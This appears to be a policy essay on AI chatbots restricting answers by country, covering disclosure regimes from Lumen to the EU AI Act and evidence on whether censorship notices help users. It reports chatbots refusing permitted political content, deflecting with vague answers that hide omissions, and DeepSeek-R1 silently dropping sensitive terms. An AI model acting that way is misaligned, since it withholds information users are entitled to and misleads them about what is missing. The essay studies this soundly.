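Providers can vary access, filters, system prompts and search results by country, but they don't always use these to keep a restriction local. Lipphardt and colleagues tested statements about religion in China and found that DeepSeek's online service refused or evaded 41.4% of them across connections from 12 countries. The same model running on the researchers' own machine refused or evaded about 24%, and GPT-4o mini 1.7%. The gap of about 17 points between the two versions of DeepSeek suggests that the company adds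 restrictions to its online service, apparently not only for users in China. The refusals and evasions that remain in the local version come from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too.

Restrictions trained into a model's weights don't depend on where the user is. When Lipphardt and colleagues told a downloaded copy of Qwen 2.5 the user's location, its rate of refusals and evasions did not change significantly. A developer could try to train a model to apply Thai rules only when the system prompt names Thailand, but the model might also learn to apply them whenever a user writes in Thai, including to a Thai student in Sydney. A separate model for each country avoids this problem, as OpenAI's reported version for the UAE might, but few countries could pay for one.

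The influence of training data depends more on the language a person uses than on where they are. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver may get answers shaped by Chinese state media that an English speaker using the same model in Shanghai may largely avoid. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School, suggested to Tang that developers could reduce this influence by not counting thousands of copies of one official article as thousands of independent sources. They would have to do so before training, because filtering the model's answers afterward can't add criticism that the model never learned.

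A developer that decides to obey Section 112 should therefore put the restriction in a filter for Thai connections and train the model to write the flyer. It should then request the flyer from Sydney, in both Thai and English, and check that it arrives. In the Australian test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer about the Thai king, so a filter could have confined the restriction to Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused four out of five when the prompt named him, and a filter could not have supplied those flyers to the user in Sydney.

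## What companies became obliged to disclose

A company whose filter withholds the flyer in Bangkok can also tell the user why it is missing, but is almost always free to decide whether to do so. Since 2002, search engines, film distributors and social networks have developed several ways of disclosing what they remove, often after an embarrassing case. Most of these are voluntary, and lawmakers wrote the few binding ones with other products in mind.

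### Scientology and the archive of takedown demands

In March 2002 the Church of Scientology complained to Google about search results that linked to Operation Clambake, a Norwegian website that criticized the church and reproduced some of its documents. Under a US copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Google risked a lawsuit unless it removed the links quickly. It removed them. It also removed the link to the site's home page by mistake, and soon restored it. Free speech advocates accused Google of censorship.

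The next month Google began displaying a message wherever it had removed results because of such a complaint. Marti's *Google Begins Making DMCA Takedowns Public* reproduced one that said Google had removed eight results and linked to the complaint on Chilling Effects, a website the lawyer Wendy Seltzer had founded that year to collect such demands. In the recorded talk *Google's Legal Issues* (Stanford eCorner, 2002), Google's leaders joked that a complaint might well list the addresses of the missing pages.

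The Scientology dispute led to this change. Matthew Cutts, a Google engineer, said the company started developing the policy after the criticism, according to Cultic Studies Review (2002). The idea for the archive predated the dispute. Seltzer and her teacher Jonathan Zittrain had discussed it at Harvard Law School in 1998, the year the copyright law passed.

Users learned more from the 2002 message than from Google.cn's vague notice four years later.

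The archive has been called Lumen since 2015 and had over 75 million notices by June 2026, according to *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026). The archive now includes court orders and government demands as well as copyright complaints. Companies choose whether to send copies, and Lumen's *About Us* warns that the project can't check whether a notice is genuine. In 2016 the law professor Eugene Volokh found that nearly 200 of about 700 court orders sent to Google were highly suspect, and confirmed that 80 were forgeries.

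An AI developer could send Lumen a written demand to change its model's answers, but no law makes it do so.

### The Global Network Initiative and Google's reports

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used his Yahoo account to email a New York website the government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) traces its concern about internet companies to his case. In February 2006 Congress questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about China at the hearing where Schrage defended Google.cn. In October 2008 Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, investors and academics to launch the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members commit to protecting free expression and privacy from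 government overreach.

The Congressional Research Service's *China, Internet Freedom, and U.S. Policy* says the companies founded GNI in response to criticism. Samway (2018), in *GNI*, dates the first meetings to late 2005, before the hearing. He took part in them as a lawyer for Yahoo. The hearing and the bills that followed may have added pressure to reach an agreement.

Under the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) *Implementation Guidelines*, member companies should ask governments to put demands in writing and interpret those demands narrowly. When they block specific content because of government restrictions, they should give users "clear, prominent and timely notice" that includes the reason and the authority responsible. Independent assessors review each company every two years, and GNI's board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort, but GNI can't impose fines.

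Google and Microsoft are members and both offer chatbots. The notice rule covers content that a company has "removed or blocked", and it's unclear whether that includes text a chatbot never generates. Other parts of the guidelines apply more easily. For example, members should look into the human rights risks of new products when they design them.

Google published its first report on government requests on April 20, 2010. The report gave the number of removal requests from each country in the second half of 2009 and how many Google had not complied with. In the announcement, Google (2010) presented the report as part of its commitment to GNI. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search engine four weeks earlier, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Google steps up pressure on Government censorship* (2010) suggested that Google was trying to make up for such controversies. That is plausible, but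 the announcement doesn't mention China.

Google's report on government requests gave no figures for China because China prohibited their release, according to Technology Liberation Front's *New Google Tool Discloses Censorship & User Data Requests from Governments* (2010). So readers couldn't learn how much China had asked Google to remove in the last months of Google.cn.

Transparency reports are now standard among large technology companies, although Ross notes that few laws require the reports to cover government demands. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them too, but such reports don't seem to cover government attempts to change a model's training data or its guardrails, the measures that keep it from giving certain answers. If Thailand asked a developer to train its model not to criticize the king, the request might never appear in the developer's report.

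A government may not need to make a demand to influence an AI company. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists formal and informal rules, investment, procurement and informal influence among the ways governments intervene. If the UAE, which has close commercial ties to OpenAI, asked for a favorable political line, it would probably do so in a contract negotiation, and nobody would count the request as a government demand.

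### Code 451

When a web server can't deliver a page, it returns a code for the reason, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. In 2012 British internet providers blocked the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay under a court order. Terence Eden, a British developer, noticed that his provider returned 403, which means the server refuses access, and asked for a separate code for censorship. The software engineer Tim Bray proposed 451, after Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen burn books. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, approved the code in December 2015. The published standard credits Eden with the suggestion.

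A page that returns 451 should also explain who made the demand, which law the demand relies on and whom it applies to. Nobody has to use the code, and some governments forbid companies to reveal that they have blocked anything. The code's main advantage is that software can recognize it, so researchers can count blocked pages automatically, much as Tanash and colleagues counted withheld tweets.

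An AI developer could attach a similar label to any answer that its filter blocked or changed for legal reasons, so auditors would not have to guess the reason from the wording of a refusal.

### Netflix's list of removed titles

In October 2018 Netflix released an episode of *Patriot Act*, a comedy show hosted by Hasan Minhaj, that criticized the Saudi crown prince over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and the war in Yemen. The Saudi communications regulator told Netflix that the episode violated the country's cybercrime law. Netflix withdrew it in Saudi Arabia in December, and the public found out from the Financial Times on January 1, 2019. Netflix said it had received a valid legal request. Saudis could still watch the episode on YouTube.

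In February 2020 Netflix published a list of the only nine titles it had ever removed in a country because of a government's demand. Five were removed in Singapore, including three shows about cannabis. The others included *Full Metal Jacket* in Vietnam, *Night of the Living Dead* in Germany and the *Patriot Act* episode. Netflix promised to report removals every year from then on.

Netflix published the list in its first report on environmental and social issues, a kind of report that investors were asking many companies for. The list followed the criticism over *Patriot Act*, but Netflix doesn't appear to have said that the criticism led to it, and we can't establish that it did.

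The list is useful to researchers, but a subscriber in Riyadh who can't find the episode is unlikely to look in a corporate report. The list also leaves out shows that Netflix avoided making or buying because it expected trouble.

### The Pentagon's rule on films altered for China

In December 2022, Congress used its annual defense law to limit the Pentagon's help to filmmakers. The Pentagon may not knowingly support a film or television project if there is demonstrable evidence that the project has complied, or is likely to comply, with a Chinese government demand for censorship. The ban covers only censorship that is material and advances China's national interest. In 2023, the Pentagon added the ban to its rules for working with filmmakers.

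The 2023 rule clearly follows from the law. Senator Ted Cruz, who had publicly complained about the missing flags on Tom Cruise's jacket in the *Top Gun: Maverick* trailer, introduced an earlier bill in the spring of 2020. PEN America's report on Hollywood and Beijing came out that August, so it can't have prompted the bill, though it may have helped the law pass.

Cruz's bill would have required studios seeking government help to list the films they had submitted to Chinese officials. The final law has no such requirement. A studio may have to satisfy the Pentagon that it hasn't given in to China, but it doesn't have to disclose anything to audiences.

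The rule would also not cover most of the cases PEN America described, because Chinese officials rarely put their demands in writing and some studios, including Sony with *Pixels*, acted without any known demand.

### Meta's notices after the Öcalan case

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and encouraged people to discuss his isolation in a Turkish prison. Öcalan is a founder of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. Facebook, as Meta was then called, prohibited support for the group and removed the post. An internal exception let people discuss the conditions of Öcalan's imprisonment, but Facebook had lost track of it in 2018, when it moved to a new review system. Facebook found the mistake and restored the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

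In its decision that July, the Board went beyond the lost exception and recommended that Facebook tell users whose posts it removes whether a government asked for the removal, and whether the reason was a national law or Facebook's own rules. Facebook's error, not a Turkish demand, seems to have caused this removal, but the user had no way to know that.

According to the Oversight Board, Meta adopted the recommendation in 2024 and published evidence that users were getting the notices. Meta reports on its response to each recommendation, so it is clear that this one led to the change, which took about three years.

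Officials often report posts under a platform's own rules rather than under the law. The platform may then remove the post worldwide, as it would after any other complaint. Ross says most transparency reports don't count these removals as government demands, and some companies told GNI the data would be complicated to collect. The Board also asked Meta to publish the number of such requests. In a document covering the second half of 2025, Meta was still tracking its progress on that recommendation.

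Meta notifies the person who wrote a post but not the people who would have read it, whereas Twitter's gray boxes informed readers too. Notifying readers is easier with a chatbot in one respect, because the person who requests the flyer would also be its first reader.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, turned some of these voluntary practices into law. If an authority in an EU country orders an online service to remove illegal content, the service must tell the person who posted it about the order, the reasons for it and the territory it covers. If a service that hosts users' content removes a post on its own initiative, it must explain which law or rule the post broke and how to appeal. Most services, apart from the smallest, must also publish at least once a year the number of orders they receive from EU countries.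 The European Commission and national regulators enforce the law and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

These duties mostly concern information that users provide, such as posts and videos, but a chatbot's answer comes from the model. If ChatGPT omits criticism of the king from an answer, it hasn't removed anything the user posted, so the rule on explaining removals doesn't seem to apply.

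Other parts of the law can apply to chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a service as a very large search engine, and in early 2026 the Commission was considering designating it. A designated company has to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to freedom of expression, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Auditors could look for regional restrictions, but designation wouldn't entitle users to a notice when a law changed an answer.

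The Commission can also examine a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has no rule that specifically requires a developer to disclose regional changes to a model. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to do three things that might reveal some of these changes:

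- They must keep technical documentation, including the main design choices in training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- They must publish a summary of the content used to train it.

If a developer trained a model for the European market never to criticize the Thai king, it might have to record this as a design choice, but only regulators would see the record. A business customer might learn about it as a limitation, but these rules would give the business's own users no right to know. If the developer instead made a separate version for Thailand and never offered it in the EU, the Act wouldn't apply to that version. Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk.

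The public summary wouldn't reveal much about state media in the training data either. Developers have to list the web domains they took the most text from, but most of the pages that repeat China's official articles aren't on known government or news sites.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its documentation form covers the reasons for design choices but has no field for differences between countries. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which could include a model that spreads a government's line to a large population. A developer would report this assessment to the AI Office and could reasonably argue that a slant for one country does not meet the definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and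 Meta refused to sign.

Another duty, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, says nothing about whose laws shaped its answers.

### US rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order describes one of the cases behind it, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures users requested. It doesn't name the model, but Google's Gemini had produced such images in February 2024. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

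The White House budget office turned the order into contract requirements that December. Vendors must give an agency their acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including details of training, system prompts and filters. If a vendor breaks the terms, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

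None of these requirements specifically covers changes made for another country. An agency that asked the right questions could discover that a vendor had trained its model to satisfy Thailand, but it's unclear whether the vendor would have to volunteer this. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, came closer in March 2026. It would require contractors to tell the official in charge of the contract, but not the public, whether they had modified an AI system to comply with rules other than US federal ones.

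For ordinary users, the nearest American equivalent is a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026. According to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), it concerns companies that train models to "surreptitiously" give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. A hidden political slant for one country might fall under the statement, but a developer could argue that its motive was legal or commercial, not ideological. Calvert considers the FTC's concern speculative but the Oversight Board's findings a real problem.

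Neither the EU nor the US rules clearly require a developer to tell ordinary users that a country's law, or a government's wishes, changed an answer. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté when it refused to write the flyer about the Thai king for a researcher in Australia. None of these rules required Google to confirm whether the lèse-majesté law was the real reason.

| Instrument | Who is told | What they are told | Voluntary or binding | Who enforces it |
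|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen (2002) | The public | The text of removal demands | Voluntary | Nobody |
| GNI guidelines (2008) | Users | What the company blocked, why and on whose authority | A commitment for companies that choose to join | GNI's board |
| Google's request reports (2010) | The public | Number of government requests and refusals | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Code 451 (2015) | Visitors and software | That a page is blocked for legal reasons | Voluntary | Nobody |
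| Netflix's list (2020) | Investors and the public | Titles removed and where | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Film rule (2023) | The Pentagon | Whether a project gave in to Chinese censorship | Binding on projects that want military help | The Pentagon |
| Meta's notices (2024) | The person who posted | Whether a government asked for the removal | Voluntary | Nobody, though the Oversight Board follows up |
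| Digital Services Act (2024) | The person who posted, and the public | Reasons for removals and number of official orders | Binding | The Commission and national regulators |
| AI Act (2025) | Regulators, business customers and the public | Design choices, limitations and a summary of training data, respectively | Binding, with a voluntary code | The Commission |
| US procurement rules (2025) | Federal agencies | How the model works and may be used | Binding on vendors | The agency that buys the model |

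### What the Oversight Board asks of AI developers

The Board's July 2026 recommendations would fill most of this gap. The Board wants developers to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training to after release. That would cover the demands about training data and guardrails that current reports seem to leave out. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, as some social media companies have done.

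When a restriction affects an answer, the Board wants the user to get a notice that names the country and the restriction. The summary of its report applies this to legal restrictions, company policies, formal requests and informal government pressure, but the closing section mentions only legal restrictions. The summary's version is much better, because a developer that followed the closing section could restrict answers as a favor to a friendly government without telling users.

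The notice would have to come from the company's own records, because a model's account of why it refused is unreliable. Those records can include a filter the company installed for Thailand, but not an unintended restriction the model learned from its training data.

The Board recommends that developers test for restrictions of that kind, report what they find and correct it. It also wants them to inform business customers through model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. A useful card could give refusal rates by country. A company in Brisbane building a tool for campaigners on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would want to know that the model refuses to criticize restrictive governments far more often than permissive ones. Developers could publish these rates without knowing why they differ.

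In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor also recommends that independent experts continuously assess the models. He is a member of the Oversight Board, which would like to do such work. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by July. The Board's stake in the recommendation doesn't make it wrong, since developers have an obvious reason to go easy on their own products.

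The Board can't compel any AI developer to follow its advice. Meta has agreed to respond to its policy recommendations, but the other five companies whose models it tested have not. When the report came out, the Associated Press emailed several of the companies for a response, according to Fortune (2026). Osmonbekov got no comment from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. As of early December 2026, none of the six appears to have publicly accepted the recommendations. OpenAI already accepts part of what the Board wants, since it promised notices about local law in its consumer products five months before the report. That promise doesn't cover informal pressure or restrictions that a model learned by accident.

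## Whether telling people about censorship changes anything

OpenAI's promise of notices and the Oversight Board's recommendations are both based on the assumption that users are better off knowing that something is missing. A notice can stop a user from mistaking a cut answer for a complete one, which matters even if she does nothing further. Supporters of narrow compliance often also hope she will look for the missing part elsewhere. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from China and predates chatbots.

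### The block on Instagram in 2014

China suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the block to study what people do when a government takes away something they use every day. They collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Instagram no longer worked there without a VPN, so anyone still posting had found a way around the country's firewall.

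The number of people posting on Instagram each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting. An app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a day. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the firewall to keep using Instagram.

With a VPN, those people could also open sites that China had blocked for years. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from the mainland that day, and views of blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users did. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the people discussing him on Twitter included about three times as many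 users who had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People mainly wanted their photos back and came across politics in the process, so the effect didn't depend on anger about censorship. Hobbs and Roberts expect it when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace, and the government seldom punishes people for getting around the block.

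These results favor making the government do the blocking over narrow compliance. A chatbot that helps with everything except criticism of the king doesn't disrupt anyone's habits, so most of its users have no new reason to get a VPN. If the developer refused to comply and Thailand suddenly blocked the whole service, many of them might get one and gain access to the uncensored version, though people with a good local substitute probably wouldn't bother. A government can also avoid this effect by acting slowly. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, which may have given users time to gradually stop using it.

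### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people use uncensored information when they can get it easily. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to a control group or to 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses the firewall. For the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign websites, followed by quizzes on foreign news with small cash prizes.

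Nearly half the students who got only the free tool for bypassing censorship never used it, and under 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy. The newsletters and quizzes raised average reading time on the Chinese edition of the New York Times from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. By comparison, American subscribers spend only about 13 minutes a week on the paper's site.

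The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. They knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to say they would protest. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the initial lack of interest, because a few quizzes would not have removed that fear. The students seem to have underestimated what they were missing, and Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

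A notice that only says something is missing doesn't do that. But the Beijing students hadn't asked for foreign news, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the Thai monarchy has already shown interest, and a notice would reach her when she wants the information. So the figure of under 5% may be too pessimistic for chatbots.

### False news in East Germany

People reacted much more strongly in East Germany in 1989, when they could see both the censored version and the facts. Tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and state media misrepresented the exodus. The ruling party's newspaper reported that someone had drugged a railway cook with a menthol cigarette and taken him to the West. Most East Germans could compare such coverage with West German television.

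In *Sometimes less is more*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) combined weekly surveys of how East Germans rated state television with daily records of what West German news programs had covered. Viewers disapproved of the state's coverage when Western reports let them see that it was misleading. Gläßel and Paula conclude that exposed censorship fueled the outrage in the weeks before the revolution.

But Western news showed East Germans the refugees, so they saw what their own news had left out. A notice that an answer omits criticism of the king reveals the omission but not the criticism, and we can't assume it would have the same effect.

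Gläßel and Paula also warn that people may turn against serious news outlets over censorship they only imagine. A developer therefore has to make sure its notices are accurate. If a model blames Thai law for a refusal that came from general caution, users may direct their anger at the wrong party.

### Why small obstacles work

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) offers an explanation for much of this. A government can frighten people away from information, flood them with distractions, or add friction by making the information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach. Roberts argues that friction is enough for most people, because they are busy and any one piece of political news is worth little to them. Friction works best when people don't notice it, and they may mistake a deliberately slowed page for a bad connection.

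Tools for getting around China's firewall cost between nothing and $25 a month at the time of the Beijing experiment, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many active Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. People do overcome friction when they have a strong reason, and *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic gave many people one.

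A user who sees a notice knows that the answer is incomplete but still has to find a source, judge whether to trust it, and perhaps install a VPN. If Roberts is right about friction, most people won't take those steps. A notice would probably help more if it named a source or a search term, because that would remove part of the work. The notices OpenAI has promised wouldn't include either. Some governments would also treat pointing to banned material as a violation in itself.

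Once people know that information has been censored, they can find it more easily in Thailand than in China, because most foreign news sites are accessible from Thailand without a VPN. The same censorship notice could therefore help a reader in Bangkok but be of almost no use to one in Shanghai.

### Google's warnings in 2012

Google's 2006 notice told Chinese users when Google itself had removed search results. By 2012 its Chinese users were searching through Hong Kong, and China's firewall cut their connection when they typed certain words. Google tried warning them about this censorship that year. Some of the words were innocent, such as the character for "river", which is also the surname of the former president Jiang Zemin.

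On May 31, 2012, Google began warning people in mainland China who entered one of these words that the search might cause a "temporary service disruption." They could go ahead anyway. The warning identified the words that caused the trouble but didn't mention censorship.

GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, reported in *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship* that the firewall disabled the feature the same day by blocking the file that contained the list. Google tried several times to get around the block, but in December it gave up and removed the warnings without an announcement. It also took down the page that explained them, according to The Next Web's *Google quietly disables notification warning Chinese search users of censorship* (2013). Google confirmed the removal to the Guardian but wouldn't explain it. An unnamed source in China told the newspaper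 that Google had decided the technical dispute was "counterproductive".

There may also have been a commercial motive. Global Voices' *China* (2013) reported that some online commentators linked the removal to Google's new partnership with the search company Qihoo 360. The timing is the only evidence for this motive.

Google doesn't appear to have published data on how users responded, so we don't know whether the warnings helped anyone find information they would otherwise have missed. The episode is better evidence of what the censors thought. They tolerated Google's vague notice in 2006 but disabled this more specific one within a day. Citizen Lab documented that for a week in November 2012, and again later, China's largest microblogging site, Weibo, replaced its usual message about restricted results with a false statement that there were no results. In both cases somebody evidently thought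 the notices worth removing, though this doesn't prove that notices work.

### What people do when a chatbot refuses

Recent experiments with chatbots mostly measure whether people like an answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine a harmless or harmful motive for a question and rate the reply. The replies included full answers, flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, suggestions of a safer topic, and vague general information that didn't admit anything was missing. People liked full answers best, followed by the vague ones, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Refusals with an explanation came next, partly because people found them more transparent.

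Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague replies as a way to keep users safe without frustrating them. That may be sensible when someone asks for dangerous instructions, but on a political question the same technique is a deflection. A developer that trains its model on user ratings could produce a model that deflects even if no government encouraged it.

Explanations have a limited effect even on satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions and answers each. Depending on the group, people saw no refusals, two or four, with or without a reason. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

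| Number of refusals | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reason made a clear difference when refusals were rare, but when they were more common, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Seeing refusals didn't change how accurate they thought the other answers were. If that holds for political omissions, a notice on one answer won't make users more suspicious of the next.

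Refusals can make people less likely to continue a conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found cases in large chat logs where the same model answered one user and refused another who asked almost the same thing. He made 13 reasonably precise comparisons, each of one model on one set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from 2023, so newer models may differ.

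Those figures give companies a commercial reason to avoid visible refusals. Kireyev measured only whether the conversation continued, so we can't tell from the figures whether notices help. A user who leaves might be giving up or looking for the answer elsewhere.

A model's refusals can also change without an announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. But GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and OpenAI had announced no such change. A user could therefore get an answer one month and a refusal the next without learning why. Work by Pattison and colleagues, cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), suggests that models may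 also refuse to help people evade a rule, even when the rule is unjust or absurd.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI system openly withheld some of its predictions and left those judgments to doctors and other clinicians. When it did, they missed more conditions than they did without AI. This happened among clinicians new to AI but not among those experienced with it. So even trained people who know that information is missing may take its absence to mean there is nothing to find.

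No published experiment appears to have tested an omission that a government required. Nahar and colleagues left out political questions, and the reasons in their refusals were missing or conflicting information. "Thai law restricts this" is a very different reason. It might make the user angry at the government instead of the chatbot, or scare her.

### Fear, bans and too many notices

Governments have used notices to scare people. In 2006 the police in Shenzhen put two cartoon officers, Jingjing and Chacha, on local websites to remind visitors that the police were watching. An official said their main purpose was to intimidate. A notice that mentions Section 112 could also intimidate a user in Bangkok, who may wonder whether the company has recorded her question.

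Research on China suggests that this fear is less common than expected. In a 2015 working paper, Roberts compared similar social media users and found that those whose posts had been censored tended to keep writing about the same subject. But China rarely punished ordinary people for a deleted post or for using a VPN, while Thailand has imprisoned people for sharing a single article. Some fear is justified in Thailand, and a user who abandons the flyer after reading about Section 112 may be making a sensible decision. It would be worse if she also stopped asking about the royal budget, which the law doesn't forbid her to discuss. Listing what remains legal in the notice could reduce that risk.

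A government can also ban notices or, as China did in 2012, disable them. A company that can no longer comply openly has to cut answers silently, refuse without giving the reason, or leave. Supporters of narrow compliance justify staying partly because users are notified, so they should treat a ban on notices as a reason to leave.

The last worry is that people stop reading notices they see all the time, as many do with website privacy policies. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) argues that even a well-written disclosure may fail if a company puts it in a section labeled for residents of one place, because everyone else skips it. A chatbot's notice avoids that problem if it appears inside the affected answer. How often users see one depends on what they ask about and how broadly the developer reads the law. Most Google.cn users would rarely have seen a notice, because few of their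 searches touched on censored subjects. A journalist who covers the Thai monarchy would see one constantly, but she is also less likely than most users to be misled by an omission.

### A study that would test notices on chatbots

A good test would give people a chatbot for a month and have them all research the same few political questions, such as whether the Thai monarchy should have less power. The chatbot's handling of those questions would vary randomly from person to person. Running the test in Thailand would be risky, because the researchers could break the law just by showing someone the full answer. Thais living in Australia would be a safer group to start with, although they would probably be less afraid than people in Bangkok.

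| Group | What people get on the restricted questions |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The arguments on both sides |
| Silent omission | The same answer without the criticism |
| Notice | The cut answer, plus the law and the type of material missing |
| Notice with a pointer | The cut answer and notice, plus where to find the missing arguments |
| Open refusal | The notice and no answer |
| No service | A message that the chatbot is blocked, with a local substitute that omits the criticism silently |

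The silent omissions should resemble real ones. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned sensitive terms in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer. Researchers could imitate this by writing a full answer and then removing the criticism. They should also show some people in the notice groups a notice once in 50 questions and others once in five, to see when people start ignoring the notices.

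Participants' satisfaction is the least important outcome to measure. The researchers should test what people know about the dispute, including how strong and how common they think the criticism is. With participants' consent, software could record whether they look for information elsewhere and whether they keep asking the chatbot about politics. A second test a month later would show which effects lasted. If 5% of the silent-omission group look elsewhere, the study needs roughly 430 people per group, or about 2,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%.

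Narrow compliance would be hard to defend if people who were notified of an omission were as wrong about the dispute as people who weren't, or if they stopped asking about subjects that are legal to discuss. If the pointer helped but a notice alone did not, the notice OpenAI has promised would be too weak.

To test the case for fitting models to local culture, the researchers should show all participants the missing arguments at the end of the study and ask which version they would have wanted. If most chose the full answer, a developer could hardly claim that it removed the criticism out of respect for their values. The researchers need to ask after participants have read the arguments, because the Beijing students didn't value foreign news until they had tried it.

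The case for leaving a market would be weaker if people with no service knew less than people with a notice. The case for staying would be weaker if people with no service instead found their way to an uncensored chatbot and learned more, as some Instagram users did with blocked websites. And if the silent-omission group was as well informed as the full-answer group, the missing criticism would matter less than supporters of all three positions assume.
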